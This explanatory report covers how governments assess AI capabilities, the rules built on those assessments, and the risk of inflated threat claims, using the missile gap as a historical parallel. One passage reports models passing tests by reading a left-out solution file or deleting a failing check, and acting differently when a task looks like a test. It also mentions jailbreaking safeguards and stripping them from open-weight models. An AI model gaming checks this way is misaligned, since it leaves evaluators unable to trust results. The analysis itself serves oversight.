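# Government assessments of AI capabilities, the rules built on them, and the risk of inflated claims

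## What an official capability assessment is

An official capability assessment is a government body's finding or statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or how dangerous it is. Government testers focus on skills that a criminal or hostile state could exploit, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make chemical or biological weapons, and working for long stretches without supervision. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work in the United Kingdom, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which changed its name in autumn 2026, does it in the United States. Their findings, and ministers' statements about them, can affect whether a company may release a model and who may use it. For example, a US executive order of June 2026 applies to models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set in a classified process.

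A capability evaluation is narrower than an official assessment. It is a test in which a model is given a set of tasks and scored on them. Official assessments mostly rely on such tests, but many decisions come between the test and the official statement, and each can raise or lower the level of danger reported to the public.

### From the tasks to the statement

Testers begin by choosing the tasks. A common guide to this work is *Best Practice* (2026), a manual from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Before running any tests, the Network asks evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly which skill they mean to measure, and then to justify their choice of tasks as a measure of that skill.

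The link between what a test measures and the capability it is meant to assess is often weak. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can attack a company's network. It could use a capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a small prepared system and retrieves a hidden string of text. A cyber range, which is a simulated network for testing whole attacks, is closer to the real task, but it may lack the security staff who would be watching a real network. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, lists this mismatch among the field's open problems, noting that people often claim a capability, such as mathematical reasoning, that differs from what the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) measured.

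A poor choice of tasks can push the result either way. If the model met the questions in its training data, the score will be too high. If every leading model already passes, testers cannot use the score to distinguish a dangerous new model from an older one. The Network also warns of a less obvious bias, in which testers who want automated marking drift towards tasks that a computer can mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened CAISI's draft guide to public comment in January 2026. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported the guide's advice that automated benchmarks work best on structured, verifiable tasks and less well where a human takes part. This limit matters to governments worried about misuse, because misuse usually involves a human.

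Next the testers try to get the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model tools like a command line, keeping the best of many attempts, and building a program, or scaffold, that guides the model through repeated rounds of work. According to research the institute cites, such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power spent on training. Testers need to push harder if the government fears a state's hackers, who would build an elaborate scaffold and pay for the computing, than if it fears a teenager who would probably just type a question.

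The measured capability of an AI agent (a model that acts step by step with tools) also depends on how much computing power the test lets it use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of models on seven benchmarks with different computing limits. Raising the limit changed the agents' measured capability and even how fast the field seemed to be moving. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, a score taken while performance is still climbing shows an agent's minimum capability, not its maximum.

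Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they report results for, the results partly reflect the tuning. The Network's remedy is to split the tasks into three sets: a handful for exploration, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody looks at beforehand, for the final result.

Testers then score the results, and their choice of scoring method can change the headline figure. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in once in ten attempts on average, and that the attempts are independent. Its average score is 10 per cent. If the testers instead count a success whenever at least one of ten attempts works, a measure called pass@10, the score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is relevant to an attacker who can retry freely and tell when he has got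 in, and the lower one to an attacker who has a single chance before being detected.

Small test sets add noise. A model that solves 15 of 30 tasks scores 50 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), about 9 percentage points, so another model that solves 18 may be no better. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* criticises evaluations that mix different notions of performance and fail to state uncertainty properly. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because models sometimes pass by finding a solution file that the testers left accessible or by deleting the check they were failing, and they sometimes behave differently when the wording of a task suggests a test.

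The last step of an assessment is putting the result into words. The Network's manual doesn't cover this step because interpreting results is outside its scope, though CAISI's draft guide has a part on analysis and reporting. Ministers and journalists rarely work from a table of scores. The AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report says that models "started completing expert-level tasks" in cyber security in 2025, meaning tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. A minister who turns this into "AI is now as good as an expert hacker" overstates the finding, because doing an expert's job takes much more than completing some expert tasks in a test.

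Governments sometimes publish test results alongside political statements. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 press release about a Chinese developer, reports that the best US model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests did find security weaknesses in the DeepSeek models, which gives his second claim some support. But whether a country should rely on foreign AI at all is a policy question that tests of three models from one company cannot settle.

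The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used more guarded language in April 2026 to describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving fast.

### Three claims about one model

Even a well-run test supports only certain claims. In an invented example, the developer of a model called Alder lends government testers a copy without safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from giving users harmful help. The testers give the model the code of a popular file-sharing program, and the model finds a flaw that would let an intruder in.

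The testers now know what Alder can do with its safeguards off, but not what a user can get from the released product. To find out, they have to test the version on sale. If it refuses the request, they attempt a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and in this example one succeeds after two days of specialist work. A fair statement would say that the product refuses a casual user but that a determined expert can get the flaw from it in two days. It would also be dated, since the developer may block the jailbreak the following week. Users of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can often remove the safeguards. When they do, they can get nearly everything the model is capable of.

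Now someone runs an older, free program on the same code. It feeds random input to software until the software crashes, and by morning it has found the same flaw. Alder is as skilled as before, but its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other available tools, looks much smaller. That risk may not be zero, because the older tool reports only a crash, and a person must still work out how to exploit it. If Alder can explain that to a beginner, it adds some risk.

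Testers measure this with an uplift study. They give one group the model and another group only the existing tools, then subtract the second group's success rate from the first's. If 30 per cent of beginners break in with Alder's help and 25 per cent without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, so the 30 per cent alone would overstate Alder's effect. The AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, described its human uplift evaluations as comparisons with existing tools such as internet search. NIST invited comments on a draft document on the subject in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence).

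The measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. If the group has only a search engine when several equally skilled models can be downloaded for free, the study overstates the danger Alder adds. The opposite mistake is to compare every model with the one released a month earlier, because each increase then looks small and nobody adds them up. An uplift figure also does not directly measure harm, which depends on how many people want to attack and on whether defenders, who can use Alder too, repair the flaw first.

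An inflated claim goes beyond the evidence about the model's capability without safeguards, what a user can get from the released product, or the danger the model adds beyond that of existing tools (its marginal risk). An understated claim puts the capability or the danger lower than the evidence warrants. "Anyone can now break into your files with Alder" is inflated, because the copy that found the flaw is not on sale and the one on sale refuses. "Alder is safe, because it refuses" is understated, because the testers got round the refusal. A claim can also be accurate about capability but inflated about marginal risk, which is probably the easiest mistake to make with an impressive test result.

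A claim is judged against the evidence available when it was made. A warning that went further than the test results supported was inflated, even if a later model proves to have the capability. After a short and badly funded test, "the testers did not get Alder to do this" is a fair report, but "Alder cannot do this" understates what Alder may be able to do, because better elicitation might have succeeded.

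### Who makes the assessments

Governments start at a disadvantage because developers know far more about their own models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government body receiving information from developers needs the security to protect it, the technical competence to understand it, the legal authority and resources to act on it, and independence. The bodies that matter most here differ widely in how much of each they have.

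CAISI has unusually good access to AI models. It is part of NIST, and so of the US Department of Commerce, which raises questions about its independence. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from other agencies may take part. By the time of the announcement in May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its access depends on agreements with the companies, and confidentiality remains a difficulty. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping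 data confidential.

By October 2026 CAISI had a new name, which the National Law Review gives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for the field, and the agency's new name is not a finding about any model.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects its most sensitive networks. It can therefore compare a model's skills with what it knows about real attackers, though outsiders can seldom check judgements based on classified evidence. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. Together with NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant uninstructed actions. Companies that follow them would share reports of such incidents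 with the NSA's centre and with CAISSI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. It works with companies to test models before and after release, and it publishes some of the results. It has no power to block a model. The trade body techUK (2024) explained that the institute is not a regulator, that its evaluations are not meant to label models "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers decide whether to release their models.

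The European Commission's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. The EU's code of practice for such models also sets a standard for developers' own tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that these tests must have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of a faulty test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

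Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its tests the same month. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May. The executive order on covered frontier models and the export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both came in June. The Network issued its manual in July. NIST had retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* by 30 September, and the joint practices with the NSA appeared on 16 October. CAISSI published its draft on uplift on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

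## The case for letting official assessments steer regulation

Many people who want governments to test AI models also think the results should help decide whether a company may release a model, and that the company's own opinion shouldn't settle the matter. They hold this view for different reasons, and some of them doubt that today's models are as dangerous as their makers claim.

*After Mythos*, a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the danger as real. Anthropic had just withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills. The group calls that decision responsible but points out that it was voluntary and that little would compel the next developer to show similar restraint. It wants independent review before release, with the developer presenting a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably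 safe for a particular use. The developer would also have to state its assumptions and what it doesn't know, as companies in aviation and energy already do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation turned this into a proposal in May 2026. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked President Trump to have large developers' models reviewed for cyber skills and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would at least advise on the testing. A developer would need a "greenlight" from the review to win federal contracts. This is weaker than a ban, since a company with few government customers could ignore it, so the group also wanted Congress to create an enforcement office that could impose civil penalties. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive,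 Dario Amodei, went further in June, arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, reached a similar conclusion from a more sceptical starting point in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He guessed that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say", but still wanted government oversight because without it the public depends on the judgement of individual chief executives.

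In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the White House science office, accepts that the danger is real but worries more about how officials will respond. He thinks they had underrated catastrophic risks and might now panic. He wants the state to have a role in AI releases, but with clear limits that the public can understand.

### Why a developer's word is not enough

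A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it has reason to play down dangers, since a finding of danger can delay a product or require expensive safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which received a "high" cyber risk rating under the company's own rules. OpenAI allegedly released the model without some safeguards that critics say the rating required. The rating itself may have been right, but a company that writes its own rules also decides what safeguards they require.

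A developer can also gain by exaggerating how powerful its model is. Claiming that a model can break into banks may impress customers and investors. Marcus quotes a friend who, after reading his draft, said that it was "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering" that serves as marketing. The friend concluded that government oversight is therefore necessary.

A warning is informative only if a developer is more likely to issue it about a dangerous model than a harmless one. If fear helps sell models, a developer might issue the same warning about both, and the public would learn nothing. This argument probably goes too far for Mythos, because Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, which costs more than issuing a press release. But most outsiders couldn't run the model to check Anthropic's warning, and a cybersecurity specialist whom Marcus also quotes complained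 that the test conditions and the part that humans played were unclear.

Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate has as much reason to want an independent test as someone who thinks they hide dangers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a graph of how long a software task models can complete, and commentators were alarmed that the figure for Mythos had reached sixteen hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that the graph counts a task length as achieved when the model succeeds only half the time, and that performance looks much lower at an 80 per cent standard.

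*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request, adds that even honest developers cannot fully understand the risks on their own. Outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied, and have no commercial ties to the developer. The report also warns, citing experience in New York, that a rule may have little effect if companies decide whether it applies to them. These points support outside testing, but not necessarily by a government agency.

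### Measuring capability or computing power

Lawmakers also have to decide which models a rule covers. Several US states and the European Union use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. This was a reasonable choice in 2024, when Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called it the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability. Developers can also estimate it before training starts.

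The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that used extra computing to work through a question before answering. It beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in a California bill that year. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing such a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of computing when the model answers.

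A compute threshold can also catch too many models. When the Biden administration adopted the 10²⁶ line in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will probably be ordinary products, but their developers will still have to pay for audits and reports.

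A capability trigger avoids both problems because it is based on the skill that worries lawmakers. If they fear attacks on computer networks, the rule applies to models that can carry out such attacks, whatever their training cost. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write such a definition and keep it up to date. Ball proposes a narrower threshold, based on the ability to find software flaws. It could never be lower than the capability of the best open-weight model, and it would rise whenever a better one appeared. This accounts for marginal risk, since restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one.

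Ball suggests testing each model without safeguards, then with the safeguards built into the model, and finally with all of the developer's safeguards, and averaging the results. Testers should report the three scores separately, because the average could mislead. A model that scores 90, 20 and 10 has the same average as one that scores 40 every time. But the first is dangerous mainly if someone steals it or gets around its safeguards, while the second gives anyone who asks the same help it would give without safeguards.

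Capability triggers also have weaknesses. Developers can't get final test results until a model has been trained, which is too late for rules about how to train it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests miss dangers nobody has thought to look for, and proposes keeping compute as the main trigger and using tests to adjust the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under regulation. They would instead regulate companies based on their size or spending.

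Americans for Responsible Innovation took up this idea in its May letter. Its review would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train advanced models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The government would test these developers' models, and what happens next would depend on the results. A developer therefore could not avoid regulation by declining to test its own models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts a similar role for compute, as a simple first filter. It is warier of thresholds based on the size of the developer, since small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did in China. A spending threshold would also miss a dangerous model that someone built cheaply.

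### When a false alarm is worth the cost

Supporters of official testing also argue that waiting for proof of harm may do more harm than restricting some models needlessly. Turan reports Amodei's warning that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could advance enormously in that time. Ball argues that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with rare catastrophes. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough.

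Needless restrictions also do harm. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office warns that customers may turn to Chinese models if they think a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. It also mentions a model whose refusals hindered people investigating cyberattacks.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a government test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, the test would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so only 4.5 of the 14 flagged models, or about 32 per cent, would be dangerous. Most of the flags would be wrong because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

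Restricting the flagged models may still be right. Let H be the harm avoided by restricting a dangerous model, and C the loss caused by restricting a harmless one. Restricting all 14 models avoids 4.5 × H of harm and causes a loss of 9.5 × C, so it is worthwhile if H is more than about 2.1 times C (9.5/4.5). In general, officials should restrict a model if the probability that it is dangerous is above C/(H + C). *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for approving manufacturing processes.

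Without a test, each model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and restricting it is worthwhile only if H is more than 19 times C. If the model passes the test, that chance falls to 0.5 in 86, and restricting it is worthwhile only if H is more than 171 times C. If it fails, the threshold is about 2.1 times C. The test result should therefore change the decision whenever H is between those two thresholds. The width of this range is the best argument for letting official assessments influence regulation.

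But the calculation depends on accurate estimates. Suppose the true harm is 1.5 times C and officials say it is 10 times. They restrict all 14 models and expect a net benefit of 35.5 × C, but cause a net loss of 2.75 × C. If the true harm is 10 times C and they say it is 1.5 times, they release all 14 and give up the net benefit of 35.5 × C. Understating the harm does more damage in this example because needlessly restricting the flagged models can never lose more than 9.5 × C, while the harm from a dangerous release has no such limit. But officials may also underestimate C, especially if a restriction keeps a useful tool from the people who defend computer networks.

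Errors about the test, or about how common dangerous models are, change the answer too:

| Assumption | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Restriction pays if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 32% | 2.1 × C |
| Test wrongly flags 1% of harmless models | 83% | 0.2 × C |
| Test wrongly flags 30% of harmless models | 14% | 6.3 × C |
| Test catches only 50% of dangerous models | 21% | 3.8 × C |
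| Only 1 model in 100 is dangerous | 8% | 11 × C |

If officials claim a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent when the real rate is 10 per cent, they will restrict models to avoid harms only a fifth as large as the cost of a needless restriction. Overstating how many dangerous models the test catches creates false reassurance. If there are five dangerous models and the test catches half of them instead of the claimed 90 per cent, 2.5 will pass on average instead of 0.5.

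A single accuracy figure can lead people to overrate a test, because it covers both easy and hard cases. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of manufacturing quality control, shows that when an item's true capability is exactly at the threshold, its chance of passing approaches one half. A test that works well on clearly weak and clearly dangerous AI models may do little better than chance on those near the threshold.

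One remedy is to test again. If a second test were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 5 of the 14 models, and about 81 per cent of those would be dangerous. This favours a short hold over an indefinite ban. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that testing should be mandatory but that decisions to block a model should be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

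### What the assessor must be like

All of this assumes that the assessor can run an accurate test. Ball puts CAISI's budget at less than $10 million and Sexton at $15 million. Both consider it too small, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Money may not be enough, though, because most of the experts work for the companies. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation would draw on company experts as well as academics and independent researchers, but Hatheway objects that a review the companies help to design isn't independent of them.

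Independence from the rest of government also matters. Ball points out that companies want to fix the flaws in their software, while governments sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying. A government with sole power over releases would therefore be tempted to keep the best models for itself. He would give much of the checking to private bodies that the government licenses and oversees. He discloses his affiliation with Fathom, a nonprofit that has worked on legislation for such bodies. Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps because the developers would pay them. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that government reviewers step aside when their agency is in a legal or contract dispute with the developer.

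Finally, the assessor must be candid about what it found and how sure it is. The same letter asks for a public catalogue of test methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details, and for audits by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. In September 2026 the group joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and others in a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, which warned the White House that it would probably lose public trust without accountability. The assessor should also publish its false-alarm rate and the estimate of harm behind a restriction, perhaps on a common hazard scale. If officials keep these secret, the public will have the same trouble with government warnings that Marcus's friend had with Anthropic's.

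## The case that official assessments exaggerate or can be abused

Some critics say that officials overstate how dangerous AI models are. Others worry more that officials have too much freedom in how they act on a finding of danger, and could use even a correct finding to punish a company they dislike. Better tests would reduce exaggeration but wouldn't limit that freedom.

### Lewis's charge of exaggeration

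James Lewis, a fellow at the transatlantic relations think tank CEPA, argued in July 2026 that the US government had overreacted to Anthropic's models. The government had just imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly out of concern that Mythos makes hacking easier, and then lifted them. Lewis accepts that AI creates cyber risks, but he thinks officials overstated how much Mythos added to them.

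Commercial software has always had exploitable flaws, he writes, and automated tools for finding them have existed for years. Mythos is the latest, or "perhaps noisiest", of these tools. At least four other countries have hacking capabilities equal or close to those of the United States, whose advantage lies more in the skill of its forces than in their tools. China had also announced two or three programs that find flaws about as well as Mythos, and if it already has that capability, the controls deny it very little.

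Lewis also questions the evidence for the controls. Governments control missiles and chemical weapons because the world has seen the harm they do. He sees no comparable record for AI, so the sudden controls looked to him "a bit like panic". If the intelligence agencies had evidence of the danger, he says, the government should have released some of it.

Most of this is an argument about marginal risk, and it is strongest against keeping Mythos from foreign governments. It is weaker for criminals, who don't have a state's hackers and might get help from a public model that they couldn't get elsewhere. Lewis himself mentions estimates that Mythos does in hours what other tools do in weeks. A tool that needs three weeks per program can check about 17 programs a year, while one that needs five hours can check about 1,750, which would be a large change even if both find the same flaws. China's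 announcement is also weak evidence, because governments gain from looking strong.

### Why honest officials might overstate a danger

Political scientists call this kind of exaggeration threat inflation. Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, quoted in an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested observer would think justified. Their edited book on the subject compares four explanations: realism (competition between states), domestic politics, psychology, and constructivism (how societies come to see something as a threat).

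Officials can exaggerate a threat without lying. According to a chapter on US foreign policy, also from the Cato Institute, leaders often describe a worst case and leave out its probability. For example, "This model could help someone shut down a power grid" might be true, but it is misleading if the chance is one in a million. The chapter blames national errors about threats mainly on leaders who deliberately mislead the public, but an honest official could overstate a danger too.

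One reason officials may exaggerate a danger is that they expect more blame for missing it than for raising a false alarm. Under the rule given earlier, a model should be restricted if its chance of being dangerous is above C/(H + C). If the harm avoided, H, is four times the cost of a needless restriction, C, the threshold is 20 per cent. But suppose an official expects 19 times as much blame for a missed danger as for a false alarm. If he protects his career, his threshold is 1/(19 + 1), or 5 per cent. He will then restrict a model that has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, at an average net loss to society of 0.5 × C. He must also defend that decision in public, which is much easier if he says the model is dangerous than if he admits it is probably harmless.

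Officials can also be blamed for needlessly restricting an AI model, since the restriction has an obvious victim with money and lawyers. According to the Cato chapter, governments may respond weakly to a threat if the response would hurt a few people a lot and help everyone else a little, because the few will organise against it. Military spending has the opposite pattern, since contractors and armed services gain a lot and each taxpayer loses a little. So a theory that explains inflated military threats might predict that officials will understate the dangers of AI, unless some organised group benefits from the alarm. Security agencies that want a larger role might benefit, as might large developers that can afford a review more easily than their rivals. Lewis suspects Anthropic of using grave warnings as publicity, although he allows that its leaders may believe them.

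Officials also depend on developers for evidence, and a developer may be the first to say that its model is dangerous. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns of "governance by streetlight", in which officials respond to whatever they happen to learn about and miss whatever developers conceal. Officials can then overestimate the danger from a candid company and overlook the danger from a secretive one. The paper adds that a developer that found dangerous biological capabilities in its model might hesitate to tell a government that reacts unpredictably.

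Officials can exaggerate even when every expert who advises them is unbiased. Suppose three experts estimate a danger independently, with normally distributed errors, and a minister always repeats the highest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high. A minister who always repeats the lowest will understate the danger by the same amount.

Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. The Cato chapter points out that few organisations can afford to find out where foreign missiles are, so the public gets most of its information about threats from the government or from analysts tied to it. Rival agencies sometimes correct each other. For example, if the army exaggerates an enemy's strength to get more soldiers, the air force may object because the money could come from its budget. But outsiders can't judge the dispute without seeing the evidence.

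### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA at first expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500.

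Soviet leaders encouraged this belief. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev said his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, reports that the agency's analysts were treating the claim as fact by June. Khrushchev later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

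In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers. Parkinson and Potter compare it with the numbers that analysts established later:

| Date | Actual number | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

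The joint estimate for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 missiles, or 35 to 50 times the actual number, which was four. According to the State Department's text of the *National Intelligence Estimate*, every member of the board responsible for it thought a force of more than 200 unlikely. The agencies had considered how far the number might exceed their forecast, but even the low end of their range was 136 missiles too high.

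The analysts had evidence that the Soviet SS-6 missile worked and that testing was continuing, so they assumed the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge, needed a great deal of support equipment, and couldn't stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders deployed only a few while their engineers worked on better designs. Tests of AI models invite a similar mistake of inferring use from capability, because a test can show that a model is able to attack a network without showing how many people will use it to do so.

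There was also evidence against a large Soviet force. An expert panel had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but only 25 had taken place. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. When analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites in early 1960, they could confirm only the known test range.

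The Air Force replied that the United States was failing to find the Soviet missiles. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan writes that intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, claimed the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs of one empty monastery couldn't refute this, because the missiles might be in another. Bird and Bird conclude that US intelligence had to prove the missiles weren't there, which required pictures of every possible launch site.

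Each armed service's estimate also suited its budget. A large Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy, whose estimates were much lower. Kaplan writes that most people in the CIA and the Air Force dismissed the low estimates partly for this reason. They also distrusted the head of naval intelligence, who had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Yet the low estimates were the most accurate. By June 1961 the Army and Navy were estimating that the Soviet Union had only "a few" ICBMs, while the Air Force said at least 120. It is reasonable to check a claim more carefully if the person making it stands to gain, but the motive doesn't show that the claim is false. The same is true of AI developers' warnings about their own products.

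Secrecy kept the dispute going. The government had been photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 spy planes, but nobody in Congress knew the planes existed. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, who had been hearing the Air Force's figures, told President Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that the senator's sources couldn't know everything but didn't mention the U-2.

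When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, testified to senators in January 1960, he withheld details about failed Soviet tests to protect his sources. The senators suspected that the administration had lowered its numbers by changing the question from what the Soviet Union could build to what it probably would build. The new question was better, but the senators couldn't see the evidence behind the answer.

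Even analysts at RAND, a research organisation funded by the Air Force, were misled. They checked whether their conclusions would still hold if the Soviet Union had only 150 missiles. They thought this figure was cautiously low because they didn't know that some intelligence agencies were predicting 50.

The first successful spy satellites flew in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 US agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, had made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs all along, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

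In a 1968 draft talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA accepted that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It partly blamed people who publicly compared the missiles the Soviet Union might build with those the United States planned to build. The CIA had an interest in saying so, but politicians did use the supposed gap, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign.

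Rosenberg (2025) observes in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* that appeals to fear have rewards as well as risks. The alarm over the Soviet launches of 1957 wasn't entirely wasteful. The United States then began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, but it also gave more financial help to college students.

Unlike the missile analysts, AI testers can run the model themselves, so they are less likely to be badly wrong about what it can do than about the harm that will follow. But the missile dispute ended when satellites allowed analysts to count the launchers. If a government restricts an AI model and no attack follows, it will be hard to tell whether the restriction worked or the danger never existed. An exaggerated warning about AI could therefore go uncorrected for longer than the missile gap did.

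### How much the lack of past harm proves

The best reply to Lewis is that a new capability has had little time to cause harm. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be harmless or to lead to an average of one serious attack a year. If attacks happen at random, a dangerous model has a 78 per cent chance of causing none in its first three months. Three months without an attack therefore reduce the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50 to 44 per cent, while two years without one would reduce it to 12 per cent. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so a lack of attacks in that period was even weaker evidence about what would happen after a public release.

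The lack of Soviet launch sites was much stronger evidence, because a programme with hundreds of thousands of workers would almost certainly have left traces. Whether a lack of evidence matters depends on how much evidence a real danger would have produced by then.

Waiting for harm is also riskier if the damage is hard to undo. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that software companies could use Mythos privately to fix flaws before attackers found them, so a few weeks' warning might have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who dismisses many warnings about AI, conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

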